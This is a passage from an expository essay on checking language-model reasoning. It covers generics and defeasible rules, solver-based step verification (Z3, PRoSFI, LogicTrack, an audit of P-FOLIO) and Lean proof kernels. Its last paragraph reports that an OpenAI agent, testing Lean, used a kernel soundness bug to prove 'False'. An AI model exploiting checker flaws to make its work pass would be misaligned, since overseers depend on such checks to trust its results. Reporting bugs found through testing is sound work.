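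One problem with SCSearch was the cost of planning, because its heuristic has to run a language model on every pair, and 1,000 premises make almost 500,000 pairs. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*, tried to replace this with arithmetic. They turned each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored a pair by

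cos(E(a) + E(b), E(g)),

where E(a), E(b) and E(g) are the vectors of the two premises and the goal. The score is high when the sum of the premises points in the same direction as the goal. For this to work, the sum of two premises has to lie near the conclusion that follows from them. Correct pairs did lie closer to their conclusions than random pairs, but pairs with only one correct premise were much harder to tell apart from correct ones. Sprague and colleagues concluded that the method wasn't yet an effective heuristic.

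He and Roy (2025), in *LogicTree*, kept the split but used general-purpose models with written instructions. Suppose the system starts from the fact that the bald eagle likes the dog. One prompt has a model find a rule whose conditions this fact partly meets, such as the rule that anyone who both needs and likes the dog also likes the tiger. Another has a model search the known facts for the missing condition, that the eagle needs the dog. The derivation prompt then contains only the rule and the two facts, from which a model concludes that the eagle likes the tiger. The program uses the goal only to rank facts and rules and to test whether the proof is complete. The rules here are statements in the puzzle, not types of inference.

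With GPT-4o, LogicTree produced a fully valid proof for 95.6 percent of problems across five datasets of such puzzles, compared with 72.0 percent for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Selection-Inference reached only 70.4 percent with the same model, even though it also hides the goal from the step writer. He and Roy found that it often ran out of steps because it chose facts and rules that didn't combine, or derived the same conclusion again. Hiding the goal helps keep individual steps valid, but a system still fails if its controller picks the wrong premises.

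Part of LogicTree's controller was a simple program that ranked facts and rules by the subjects and verbs they shared. With this ranking, LogicTree took an average of 23.5 steps to reach a result on ProofWriter's puzzles, compared with 30.6 when a language model did the ranking and 47.0 when the order was random. The puzzles use repetitive wording and supply every premise, so counting shared words probably works better on them than on ordinary text.

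Two systems still have separate planners, but translate the premises into logical notation before drawing conclusions. *Matrix as Plan* (2026) divides the work among six prompts to a language model, which translate the puzzle, plan the proof, carry out the plan and revise it. In *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning* (2026), the planner sets out to prove both a statement and its negation. For each, it selects premises and names rules such as modus ponens and modus tollens, and a separate module carries out the deduction. This system keeps types of inference as part of the plan, where they help direct the search.

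Reasoning models usually have no separate controller. Lee and colleagues label two kinds of links in the text these models write before answering. "Infer" links draw a conclusion from earlier statements, and "decompose" links break a goal into smaller ones. The same model writes both kinds, and the question stays in its input throughout.

Two other systems let the model see the goal while it writes steps, and isolate each step only when they check it. In *LogicTrack* (2026), the model has the question and all earlier steps in its input, but it must list the premises and background explanation that each step uses. A solver, a program that applies logic to formulas, then tests whether the conclusion follows from those alone. *Prove What You Can* (2026) likewise checks each derived claim against only the statements cited to support it. The goal can still influence which claims the model proposes,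 but it isn't used as a premise when the claims are checked.

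## Whether operations on ordinary language can be sound

Isolating a step makes it easier to check but doesn't make it valid. The argument for operations holds only if each operation yields only valid steps, and there are two separate reasons to doubt that operations on English sentences can do this.

One reason operations on ordinary language can be unsound is that a trained operation imitates a rule and sometimes gets it wrong. In one sample, ParaPattern got 15 percent of EntailmentBank's substitutions wrong. Naming the rule doesn't prevent such errors, though better models make fewer.

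The other reason is that English is less strict than a formula, in which "all" allows no exceptions and a symbol keeps one meaning throughout a proof. This would apply even to a perfect model. If an operation always writes exactly the conclusion a rule prescribes when sentences appear to fit the rule, but can still go from true premises to a false conclusion, training it to follow the rule more closely won't help.

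### Generics and exceptions

"Birds fly" and "Pip is a bird" look like the premises of the planet chain, so the perfect operation produces the conclusion "Pip flies". But Pip is a penguin, so the conclusion is false even though both premises are true, and the step is invalid.

Universal instantiation fails here because it needs a premise about all birds, and "Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement without a word like "all" or "most". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, generics carry no information about how many members of a kind have the property. "Dogs are mammals" seems to require that every dog be a mammal, while "ravens are black" allows exceptions. Reading generics as claims about most members doesn't work either. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* notes that "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most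 Canadians are, and that "ducks lay eggs" is true although only some ducks do.

Changing the premise to "all birds fly" makes the step valid but the premise false. "Most birds fly" is true, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that a bird probably flies if we know nothing else about it. "All birds except penguins, ostriches and emus fly" is closer to the truth, but it omits other exceptions, such as kiwis, chicks and birds with broken wings.

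An inference from a generalisation can be unsound even when the generalisation includes the word "usually". Bostrom and colleagues count as valid a step in which their model infers that building homes usually harms an ecosystem, from the premises that humans changing an ecosystem usually harms it and that building homes changes an ecosystem. The conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow, because home building could be an exception. The same pattern leads from "birds usually fly" and "penguins are birds" to the false conclusion that penguins usually fly.

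Language models have often treated generics, such as "Cats are cute", as if they began with "all". *Generics and Default Reasoning* asked 28 models, none newer than 2024, whether "Chuck is cute" deductively follows from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". The models scored an average of 25 percent on questions of this kind, where the right answer is "no", and 75 percent when the premise began with "all" and the right answer was "yes". Some models may have favoured "yes" whatever the premise, so misreading generics may not explain the whole gap.

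### Contraposition

Contraposition turns "birds fly" into "what does not fly is not a bird", and Pip is again a counterexample. The rule is sound for "all birds fly", but not for the generic statement "birds fly".

ParaPattern's training data doesn't make this distinction, because its search patterns for contraposition don't require the word "all". One of them matches "Birds with wings fly", which the template would turn into "Birds that do not fly do not have wings". That is false, because penguins and ostriches have wings but don't fly. A model that learned the template perfectly would make the same mistake.

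Adding "typically" to both sentences may not help. Imagine a town with 1,000 adults, 800 of whom have driving licences, and 150 children, who have none. Adults there typically have licences, but 200 of the 350 people without one are adults, so it is false that people without licences are typically not adults. To draw that conclusion, one would also need to know how many children there are.

This is a counterexample if "typically" means "in most cases", but logicians disagree about how to read such statements. Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2025) point out that many reject contraposition for reasoning with exceptions because of examples about birds, but argue that nobody has given a fully compelling reason to reject it.

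Contraposition can fail for ordinary "if" sentences even without generics. Someone who looks at a slightly damp street may say, "If it rained, it didn't rain hard." The contrapositive is "If it rained hard, it didn't rain", which is absurd. One repair is to replace the original sentence with "Either it didn't rain or it rained lightly", from which one can safely infer that it didn't rain hard.

### Substitution inside belief reports

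If Tom believes that salt dissolves in water, then substituting "sodium chloride" for "salt" gives "Tom believes that sodium chloride dissolves in water". This may be false even though salt is sodium chloride, because Tom may never have heard of sodium chloride.

The rule that fails here lets us exchange two names for the same thing. It is sound for statements about salt, but a belief report also depends on how the believer thinks of salt. Universal instantiation also fails in belief reports. Tom can believe that all metals conduct electricity without believing that gallium does, if he doesn't know that gallium is a metal. Verbs such as "hopes", "doubts" and "expects" have the same effect as "believes".

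One way to repair the inference is to add the premises that Tom knows salt is sodium chloride and has combined this with his belief that salt dissolves in water. Another is to move the name outside the clause that states his belief, as in "Salt is a substance that Tom believes dissolves in water." On the usual reading, this sentence is about the substance, whatever anyone calls it, so "sodium chloride" can replace "salt".

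### Ambiguous words and unclear scope

"Fly" can mean to move through the air under one's own power or to travel by air. Suppose the first step in a chain combines the facts that Pip travelled to London by aeroplane and that anyone who travels by aeroplane flies, giving the conclusion that Pip flies. The next step combines this conclusion with the statement that animals that fly have wings strong enough to lift them, giving the conclusion that Pip has such wings.

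This is equivocation, a change in a word's meaning partway through an argument. Modus ponens needs the same condition in both premises, but the second step has two different conditions with the same spelling. Replacing "flies" with "travels by aircraft" in one place and "flies with its own wings" in the other shows that the conditions differ.

Isolating the steps can make equivocation harder to catch. If a step model receives only "Pip flies" and the sentence about wings, nothing in its input shows that "Pip flies" refers to a plane journey. ParaPattern learned to match different phrases that mean the same thing, but none of Bostrom and colleagues' tests with altered wording covered whether it could detect one word being used with two meanings.

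A sentence can also be ambiguous when every word in it has one meaning. "Some vaccine protects against every strain" could mean either of these:

- ∃v∀s P(v, s): there is one vaccine that protects against every strain.
- ∀s∃v P(v, s): for every strain, there is a vaccine that protects against it.

If there are two strains and each has its own vaccine, only the second reading is true. An operation might call the vaccine V and conclude that V protects against both strains. The rule for naming something known to exist permits this on the first reading, but not on the second, where the choice of vaccine depends on the strain and there may be no single vaccine to call V. Either of the longer English versions removes the ambiguity.

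"All metals are not magnetic" has a similar problem. If it means that not all metals are magnetic, it is true but implies nothing about iron. If it means that no metals are magnetic, universal instantiation gives "iron is not magnetic", which follows validly from a false premise. Writing "not all" or "no" removes the ambiguity.

### Carroll's regress

Many of these repairs add a premise or make one more precise. *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Carroll's 1895 dialogue, shows why writing the rules themselves into the chain would still leave something to the reasoner.

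Achilles presents a small piece of geometry. Premise A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, B is that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, and the conclusion Z is that those sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and asks Achilles to make it accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

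The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, because that would require another premise:

- D: If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D as well, and the same thing happens again. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps and is no closer to Z.

A rule is something a reasoner does with premises, and writing it down only adds another premise. Any guarantee that a step is valid therefore depends on the procedure that applies the rules. For formulas, a short program that matches symbols can apply them reliably. A prompt that spells out modus ponens gives a language model the equivalent of C, but the model still has to infer Z from A, B and C. The prompt may make the right conclusion more likely, as the ontology rules did for Qwen3-32B, but it can't guarantee that the model reaches it.

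A premise like C would also complete any enthymeme. It is unnecessary if the argument is already valid, and otherwise it is as doubtful as the step it is supposed to support.

### Inferences that depend on content

Some philosophers think an inference can be good without fitting a formal pattern. Corfield's *Brandom and material inference* contrasts "A and B, therefore A", which works whatever A and B are, with "C is west of D, therefore D is east of C". The second inference is just as good, but it fails if "west" is replaced with "larger" and "east" with "older". Philosophers call an inference that depends on the meanings of its words in this way a material inference. Wilfrid Sellars held that people who make the second inference are not silently adding the premise "if X is west of Y, then Y is east of X" and using modus ponens. He, and later Robert Brandom, treated material inference as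 primary.

If they are right, a fixed list of formal rules leaves out much of how people reason. Adding material rules would require one rule for "west" and "east", another for "parent" and "child", and so on through the vocabulary.

Trained operations already make material inferences without labelling them. Given that the United States is located in the northern hemisphere and that New York is a state in the United States, Bostrom and colleagues' substitution model generated the conclusion that New York is located in the northern hemisphere. This inference depends on the meaning of "located in". If the first premise were that the United States has fifty states, the same pattern would yield the false conclusion that New York has fifty states. The pattern can fail even with "located in". People say that France is in the northern hemisphere, but Réunion, a French island, is in the southern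 one.

A logician can reply that a checker can require a linking premise even where people infer "east" directly from "west", because it doesn't need to copy human psychology. A reader can then judge whether the premise is true. This is a good reply for such cases, but Carroll's regress shows that not every inference can require its own linking premise, since modus ponens would then need one too. Every system has to perform some inferences without further premises, and formal logic keeps these few and independent of subject matter.

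Brandom also argues that further premises can usually overturn material inferences outside mathematics and fundamental physics. If I strike a dry, well-made match, it will light, but not if it is also in a very strong electromagnetic field. If it is also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks the field, it will light after all. A list of strictly valid rules can't include the original inference, from striking the match to its lighting, as it stands.

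### Restricting the language or stating the exceptions

One way to keep strict validity is to allow only sentences with a fixed meaning, as ProofWriter does in its invented worlds. There, "Kind people are young" means that every kind person is young, and the templates avoid most of the ambiguities above. Ordinary text doesn't follow these conventions, so someone has to rewrite it first and may introduce a mistake, such as turning "birds fly" into "all birds fly", before any rule is applied. Translation into logic carries the same risk.

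Another way is to keep the rule strict and put the exceptions in the premises. Nobody can list every exception, but logicians can use a single condition, Ab(x), which means that x is abnormal in some way that matters to flying. With B for "is a bird", F for "flies" and p for Pip, the chain becomes:

1. ∀x((B(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x)) → F(x)) (starting fact)
2. B(p) (starting fact)
3. ¬Ab(p) (assumption)
4. F(p) (from 1, 2 and 3)

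This inference is valid. If it turns out that Pip doesn't fly, lines 1 and 2 imply that Pip is abnormal, so line 3 was false and the reader can see that it should be withdrawn. This seems the best of the repairs for explanations that people will check, because it keeps the inference valid and states the risky assumption explicitly. But it gives no guidance on when to assume line 3.

### Defeasible rules

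A defeasible rule gives that guidance by allowing a conclusion unless something defeats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* covers formal approaches including default logic, which applies a default when nothing known conflicts with it, and circumscription, which assumes that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow.

Programs can apply such rules exactly. In answer set programming, the rule about birds looks like this:

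flies(X) :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).

Answer set programming (ASP) can express the rule that X flies if X is a bird and the program can't derive that X is abnormal. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had language models translate problems into ASP. On problems with defaults and exceptions, this worked much better than translating them into the stricter logic of ordinary solvers. Most of the system's performance came from letting the model repeatedly correct its own program.

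Other systems keep strict and defeasible rules apart and treat reasoning as a contest between arguments. In ASPIC+, the framework that Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, use for a benchmark, one can attack the argument that Pip flies in three ways:

- **Undermining** attacks a premise, for example with evidence that Pip is a bat.
- **Rebutting** attacks the conclusion, for example by pointing out that Pip is a penguin and penguins don't fly.
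- **Undercutting** attacks the use of the rule, for example by arguing that "birds fly" doesn't apply to newly hatched chicks.

Preferences between rules help decide which attacks succeed. A rule about penguins normally overrides one about birds because it is more specific. If Quakers are pacifists, Republicans aren't, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, neither rule overrides the other, and no conclusion follows about whether he is a pacifist.

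The result can also depend on how one compares arguments. Under the "last-link" principle, arguments are compared by their last defeasible rules, and under "weakest-link" by their weakest part. A program can compute which arguments survive under whichever convention is chosen, but an argument's survival doesn't guarantee that its conclusion is true if its premises are.

Labelling the rules doesn't remove the statistical problem either. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,440 problems, mostly in symbols, so ambiguous English played little part. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fully solved 82 percent of the problems overall, 93 percent under last-link and 72 percent under weakest-link. Many models got most of an answer right but not all of it. When asked which claims survived, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 90 percent for partial correctness but got the whole answer right in only 34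 percent of problems.

Defeasible rules also weaken the case for checking steps in isolation. A checker can approve a strict step from its premises alone, because adding premises never makes a valid step invalid. With default rules, "Pip is a bird" supports "Pip flies" only until the system learns that "Pip is a penguin", perhaps from a part of the tree that the step model never receives. The system has to look for such exceptions among all the available facts and, if it finds one, withdraw the later conclusions that depend on the step.

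Models don't reliably withdraw conclusions. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave nine models default rules about invented objects and then added facts one at a time. Nearly all the models were better at accepting evidence for what they had already concluded than evidence against it. Several correctly identified that a new fact weakened a conclusion but still kept the conclusion. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 answered 64 percent of the easier default questions correctly and 55 percent of the harder ones.

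### False starting facts

Even perfect rules don't guarantee a true answer if the premises are false. Carroll's dialogue also mentions a reader who agrees that Z follows from A and B but doesn't accept A and B. This position is reasonable, because someone can accept every step in a chain and still have no reason to believe the answer if they don't accept the premises.

A valid chain with a false premise gives no good reason to believe its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. For example, "all fish live in water" and "whales are fish" validly imply that whales live in water. Whales do live in water, but the chain doesn't support that conclusion because whales aren't fish.

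Premises that contradict each other are worse, because classical logic then allows a proof of anything. Suppose a system reads "birds fly" as "all birds fly", and also has the premises that Pip is a penguin, that penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. It can prove both that Pip flies and that Pip doesn't. From "Pip flies" it can infer "Pip flies or the Moon is made of cheese", and since Pip doesn't fly, it can conclude that the Moon is made of cheese. Every step follows a sound rule, so checking the steps reveals nothing wrong. Testing the premises for contradictions would catch this case, but not the one about whales, whose premises are consistent.

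## Checking each step with a logic solver

A logic solver can find contradictions in a set of premises, and the same test can show whether a step is valid. Solvers work on formulas, so a person or a program has to translate the sentences first. After that, the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what a reader would typically infer.

### Testing a step by refutation

A solver such as Z3 takes a set of formulas and checks whether they can all be true together. The set is satisfiable if some possible situation makes them all true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

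To check a step with premises S and conclusion c, a program adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and runs the solver on the whole set:

S entails c exactly when S ∪ {¬c} is unsatisfiable.

A counterexample to the step is a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If none exists, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, so the step is valid.

Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, work through an example from P-FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems with derivations that people wrote out step by step. The problem is about a monitor called LG34, and the derivation uses three of its premises:

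- All monitors in the lab are cheaper than their original prices: ∀x(LabMonitor(x) → Discounted(x))
- If a monitor is cheaper than its original price, its resolution is 1080p: ∀x(Discounted(x) → A1080p(x))
- LG34 is in the lab: LabMonitor(LG34)

The statement to judge is that LG34 does not have a resolution of 1080p. The official answer is "false", so the derivation has to show that LG34 does have this resolution. It takes two steps:

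1. LG34 is discounted, because it is in the lab and all lab monitors are discounted. The solver receives these two premises and ¬Discounted(LG34). For LG34, the general premise gives Discounted(LG34), which contradicts the negation. The set is unsatisfiable, so the step is valid.
2. LG34 has a resolution of 1080p, because it is discounted and all discounted monitors have that resolution. The solver receives Discounted(LG34), the second general premise and ¬A1080p(LG34). This set is unsatisfiable for the same reason.

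Suppose the annotator had cited only the general premise for the first step. The solver would then receive ∀x(LabMonitor(x) → Discounted(x)) and ¬Discounted(LG34), which can both be true if LG34 is not a lab monitor. The step would fail, even though the missing fact is available in the problem.

The check doesn't use the names of the rules. The annotator labelled both steps "universal instantiation", although each also needs modus ponens, and both pass because their conclusions follow. A system can therefore check isolated steps without giving them types. The check also doesn't limit the size of a step. A single step from all three premises to the answer would be valid but would explain less.

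Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide entailment for every set of first-order formulas, so a solver sometimes returns "unknown" or runs out of time. Ansari and Liza allowed five seconds per query, and Z3 decided every query.

### Screening out contradictory premises

Contradictory premises, such as those about Pip the penguin, allow a proof of anything. No situation makes them all true, so adding ¬c always gives an unsatisfiable set, and any conclusion c passes the refutation test.

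The remedy is to run the solver on the premises alone before adding the negated conclusion. If the premises are unsatisfiable, the step doesn't pass. Ansari and Liza do this for the premises that each step cites. They also found that the full set of premises was consistent in every problem they used. Checking the full set matters because the premises cited in one step can contradict those cited in another, even when each step's premises are consistent.

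This screen can also block valid proofs by contradiction. Such a proof temporarily assumes the opposite of its conclusion and derives a contradiction, so one of its steps cites contradictory statements by design. A checker that accepts these proofs has to keep track of temporary assumptions.

### Training a model on the solver's verdicts

A developer can use the check as a training reward, in place of one based only on the final answer. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) call their version PRoSFI in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on ProverQA, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives its premises both in English and as formulas.

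The model first reasons in English and then writes a list of steps. Each entry has an identifier, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, a conclusion written as a formula, and the name of a rule. To keep steps small, each may have at most four dependencies. One puzzle asks whether Hattie fails to gain community respect, given that:

- h₁: If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
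- h₃: Hattie has moral courage.
- h₄: Everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles.

After training, the model derived from h₃ and h₄ that Hattie stands up for her principles. It combined this with h₁ to reach ¬(¬gains_community_respect Hattie), the formula for the answer "false". A program turns each entry into a separate small problem and passes it to a formal prover, such as Z3 or Lean. The reward for the whole attempt is:

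- 1 if the answer is right and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is right but at least one step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct
- 0 otherwise

One bad step therefore costs as much as several, which makes sense because a single invalid step is enough to break a chain's guarantee.

Chen and colleagues compared this with a reward for the answer alone and with a version in which the model had to write complete proofs in Lean. They tested the models on hard ProverQA puzzles and on a set of 128 even harder ones called Extra. They defined "soundness" as the share of all attempts that have both a right answer and valid reasoning, as judged by another language model, GPT-OSS-120B. It doesn't measure whether the premises are true, since the puzzles are invented.

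| Training | Hard: right answer | Hard: "sound" | Extra: right answer | Extra: "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer alone | 91.31% | 21.97% | 86.96% | 11.87% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.29% | 33.11% | 83.15% | 10.45% |
| PRoSFI | 92.97% | 76.07% | 91.94% | 56.10% |

Before any of this training, the model answered 46 percent of the hard puzzles correctly and reasoned validly in 9 percent, so about one in five of its right answers had valid reasoning. Training on answers alone doubled the number of right answers but raised that proportion only to about one in four, compared with four in five for training with PRoSFI.

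The answer-trained model often used everyday associations instead of the premises. In one puzzle it treated "not self-centred" as meaning "selfless". In another it concluded that Alvaro had overcome a challenge because he was facing adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing goals. The premises don't support these steps, though many readers would find them plausible.

The Lean version mostly failed to produce useful proofs. Only about 14 percent of its attempts on the hard puzzles earned the full reward, and the proofs that passed were often a single automatic command with little relation to the English reasoning. The paper's text describes both accuracy and soundness as lower than with answer-only training, but its table shows this only for the Extra puzzles.

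PRoSFI also helped on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Chen and colleagues trained on puzzles with three to seven islanders and tested on puzzles with eight. PRoSFI and answer-only training had similar accuracy, at 97 and 94 percent, but soundness was 81 percent with PRoSFI and 48 percent with answer-only training.

These gains are too large to be due to chance, but their cause is uncertain. No version combined PRoSFI's list of steps with an answer-only reward, so the format may have helped. The judge wasn't used in training, so the model is less likely to have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. But Chen and colleagues checked the judge by hand on only 20 outputs. It was right about all ten from the answer-trained model and slightly too strict on the ten from PRoSFI, rejecting two for minor faults such as naming the wrong rule.

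Soundness also remains well below 100 percent after training. Some attempts still contain steps that fail the prover. In others, every listed step passes, but the list omits part of the English reasoning. The prover checks only the list, so it cannot guarantee that the omitted reasoning is valid.

### Checking while the model writes

*LogicTrack*, in which the model lists the premises and background explanation for each step, applies the solver as each step appears, so that a bad step doesn't affect later ones. GPT-4o-mini does the translation, and the solver is Z3. The program then gives the step a score:

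score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the step's premises come from the problem, its background assumptions are acceptable and the whole set is consistent, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the premises imply the opposite or the translation remains unreadable after several attempts.

If the step scores at least 0.8 and the chain's average is at least 0.5, the model continues. Otherwise the program sends the model a short report of what went wrong, and the model rewrites the step (backtracking).

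With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on FOLIO, the set of problems that P-FOLIO extends, the share of unverified steps fell from 75.63 to 27.79 percent. Accuracy fell from 79.31 to 77.59 percent. Both accuracy figures match counts out of 116 problems, so the drop is two problems and could easily be chance. An unverified step may still be valid, because a bad translation can also make a step fail.

With LogicTrack, Gemini's share of unverified steps rose on three of the eight benchmarks, including one on tax law. GPT-4o-mini improved on all eight, but it still gave both a right answer and a fully verified chain on only 47 percent of problems on average, up from 22 percent without LogicTrack.

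LogicTrack makes some allowances that help the model keep going but weaken the guarantee:

- **Partial credit for undecided steps.** If the solver can't settle a step, its verification score is a fixed number between 0 and 1, because the step may be valid but too difficult for the solver. If fidelity and verification had equal weight, a partial credit of 0.6 would be enough for an undecided step to pass.
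- **Background assumptions judged by a model.** A step may add an assumption such as "a father is a parent". GPT-4o-mini decides whether the assumption is acceptable, under instructions to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts with the problem. A false assumption that conflicts with nothing in the problem can therefore pass, and the solver will treat it as a premise.
- **Forced progress.** If the model's retries fail too, the program keeps the version with the highest score and continues.

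Partial credit may cover more than hard cases. The scoring rules mention conclusions that follow from the premises, conclusions that the premises contradict, and undecided ones. In many invalid steps, the premises neither imply the conclusion nor contradict it. The premises about John Paul II and the Vatican, for example, don't imply that he is a pope or that he isn't. If such steps count as undecided, they earn partial credit even when the solver has found a counterexample.

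A lenient judge doesn't make the solver's verdict wrong, but it leaves the reader to decide whether the assumption is true.

The paper also tested whether models could learn to backtrack without the solver, by training them on about 6,000 examples that included mistakes and the solver's corrections. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose to 68 percent, compared with 57 percent when the original model used the solver. But about 43 percent of the trained model's steps were unverified, about the same as the original model's 42 percent and well above the 19 percent with the solver.

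### What a translation has to preserve

A solver's verdict applies to the formulas. For it to apply to the sentences as well, the translation has to meet two conditions. Let S and c be the premises and conclusion in English, and S* and c* their formulas. The solver shows that S* entails c*. The English step is then valid if:

- S entails S*, meaning that the premises' formulas claim no more than the sentences do, and
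- c* entails c, meaning that the conclusion's formula claims no less than the sentence does.

Together these give a chain from S to S* to c* to c. Translating "birds fly" as ∀x(Bird(x) → Flies(x)) breaks the first condition.

The LG34 problem contains a small example of the same fault. Its second premise is about monitors, but the formula ∀x(Discounted(x) → A1080p(x)) implies that anything discounted has a resolution of 1080p. This causes no error if we assume the problem is only about monitors. With the stricter formula ∀x((Monitor(x) ∧ Discounted(x)) → A1080p(x)), the second step of the derivation would fail because it doesn't cite the fact that LG34 is a monitor.

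A statement in the middle of a chain is the conclusion of one step and a premise of another, so its formula has to match the sentence exactly for both English steps to be valid. If the goal is only to check whether the answer follows from the starting facts, the translations of those facts and the answer still have to be right. The formulas in the middle don't have to match their sentences, as long as each follows from earlier ones.

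Translation can also correct a mistake accidentally. If a person writes an invalid step and a language model turns it into the formula the person should have written, the solver will approve a step the person didn't write. Ansari and Liza told their translator, OpenAI's o3-mini, to copy each statement exactly, without fixing apparent errors, and to leave the formula blank if the problem's existing vocabulary couldn't express the statement.

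### An audit of 386 human derivations

Ansari and Liza used this method to check the human derivations in P-FOLIO. They needed problems whose premises already had usable formulas, which many problems lacked. Of 763 problems with a definite answer and readable formulas, 354 had translated premises that didn't entail the official answer. In 75 of these, the conclusion used a term that appeared nowhere in the premises, and in 45 the formulas used inconsistent names for the same thing. The cause was unclear in 146 cases, some of which may have had a wrong official answer rather than a wrong formula.

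They also dropped 23 problems that worked only after someone added or removed a bracket, which left 386. In 202 of these, or 52.3 percent, every step passed and the derivation reached the required answer. The individual steps did much better:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Followed from the premises cited | 1,075 |
| Followed only from the problem's full set of premises | 191 |
| Human reasoning error | 21 |
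| Translation error | 11 |
| Error in the dataset's own formulas | 7 |
| No usable translation | 143 |
| Stopped before the solver test, mostly because a cited step was missing | 66 |
| Total | 1,514 |

Of the 230 steps that failed the solver's first test, 191 passed when Ansari and Liza added the rest of the problem's premises. One derivation concludes that some German politician was a member of both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag, but it cites only the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both. It should also have cited the other premise, which includes the fact that Schmidt was a German politician.

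A person had to find the cause for the remaining 39 steps. In a typical human error, the premise is that the song "As It Was" is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that it is neither. But ¬(P ∧ Q) implies only that at least one of P and Q is false. The song is recent, so the annotator reached a true conclusion by an invalid step.

In another case, the annotator correctly inferred that Wildfeed is a program from the premise that Wildfeed is an unannounced program. The valid step failed because the formulas didn't match. In the dataset's formula, "Wildfeed" is a property that something can have, but o3-mini treated it as the name of a thing. In a third case, the error was in the dataset, where Bob is a businessman in the English premise but only a business person in its formula.

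Only 21 of the 1,305 steps that reached the solver (1.6 percent) were confirmed human reasoning errors. Valentino and colleagues found far more invalid arguments in their audit, but those explanations often relied on unstated premises, while P-FOLIO's problems supply the premises the reasoning needs. The 52.3 percent figure therefore reflects a strict standard for citing premises and the difficulty of translation more than how well the annotators reasoned.

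Steps that pass can also contain errors. Ansari and Liza examined 50 of the 1,075 steps that passed and judged 46 translations faithful. Of the other four, three were formulas stronger than the original sentences. This is harmless for the step itself, because if the stronger conclusion follows, so does the weaker one, but a later step may rely on the extra claim. The fourth formula changed the meaning and may have produced a false pass. With a sample of 50, the true share of unfaithful translations could be from about 3 to 19 percent, or roughly 35 to 200 of the steps that passed.

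Newer models would probably translate more accurately than o3-mini, which dates from early 2025. But they can't fix the problems in the dataset's own formulas, and they still have to choose one meaning for an ambiguous sentence.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

Proof assistants give a stronger guarantee because a small program checks every step of a complete formal proof. Most of the AI mathematics of 2026 relies on a proof assistant called Lean. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a component called the kernel checks the proof against fixed logical rules.

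The kernel doesn't have to find the proof, so it can be much smaller than the software that does. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, compared with millions for the tools and libraries around it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that those other parts don't have to be trusted, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof wherever it came from. According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), trust rests on the kernel and the statement being proved, "never on the model that produced the proof".

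In terms of Carroll's regress, the kernel is the procedure that applies the rules, and people can inspect it. It can check a proof of any length, even from an unreliable author, so it is well suited to language models.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Fermat's Last Theorem and a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among the theorems that now have formal proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with the results written fully in Lean. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related results with Levent Alpöge, published three that Lean had verified but held back another until its check finished.

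In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean with no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No person could have checked a chain of this length by reading it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

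1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

The criteria come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about how to interpret that claim when AI has written the code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the kernel accepted all 175,187 modules. The main theorems also depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the desired result, or something that implies it, as an extra axiom.

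A kernel can have bugs, and AI has become good at finding them. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes one found with the help of an OpenAI model, and three later soundness issues that OpenAI reported after testing Lean with AI. An OpenAI agent used one of the three to prove "False" in two ways. Anything follows from "False", just as it does from contradictory premises.

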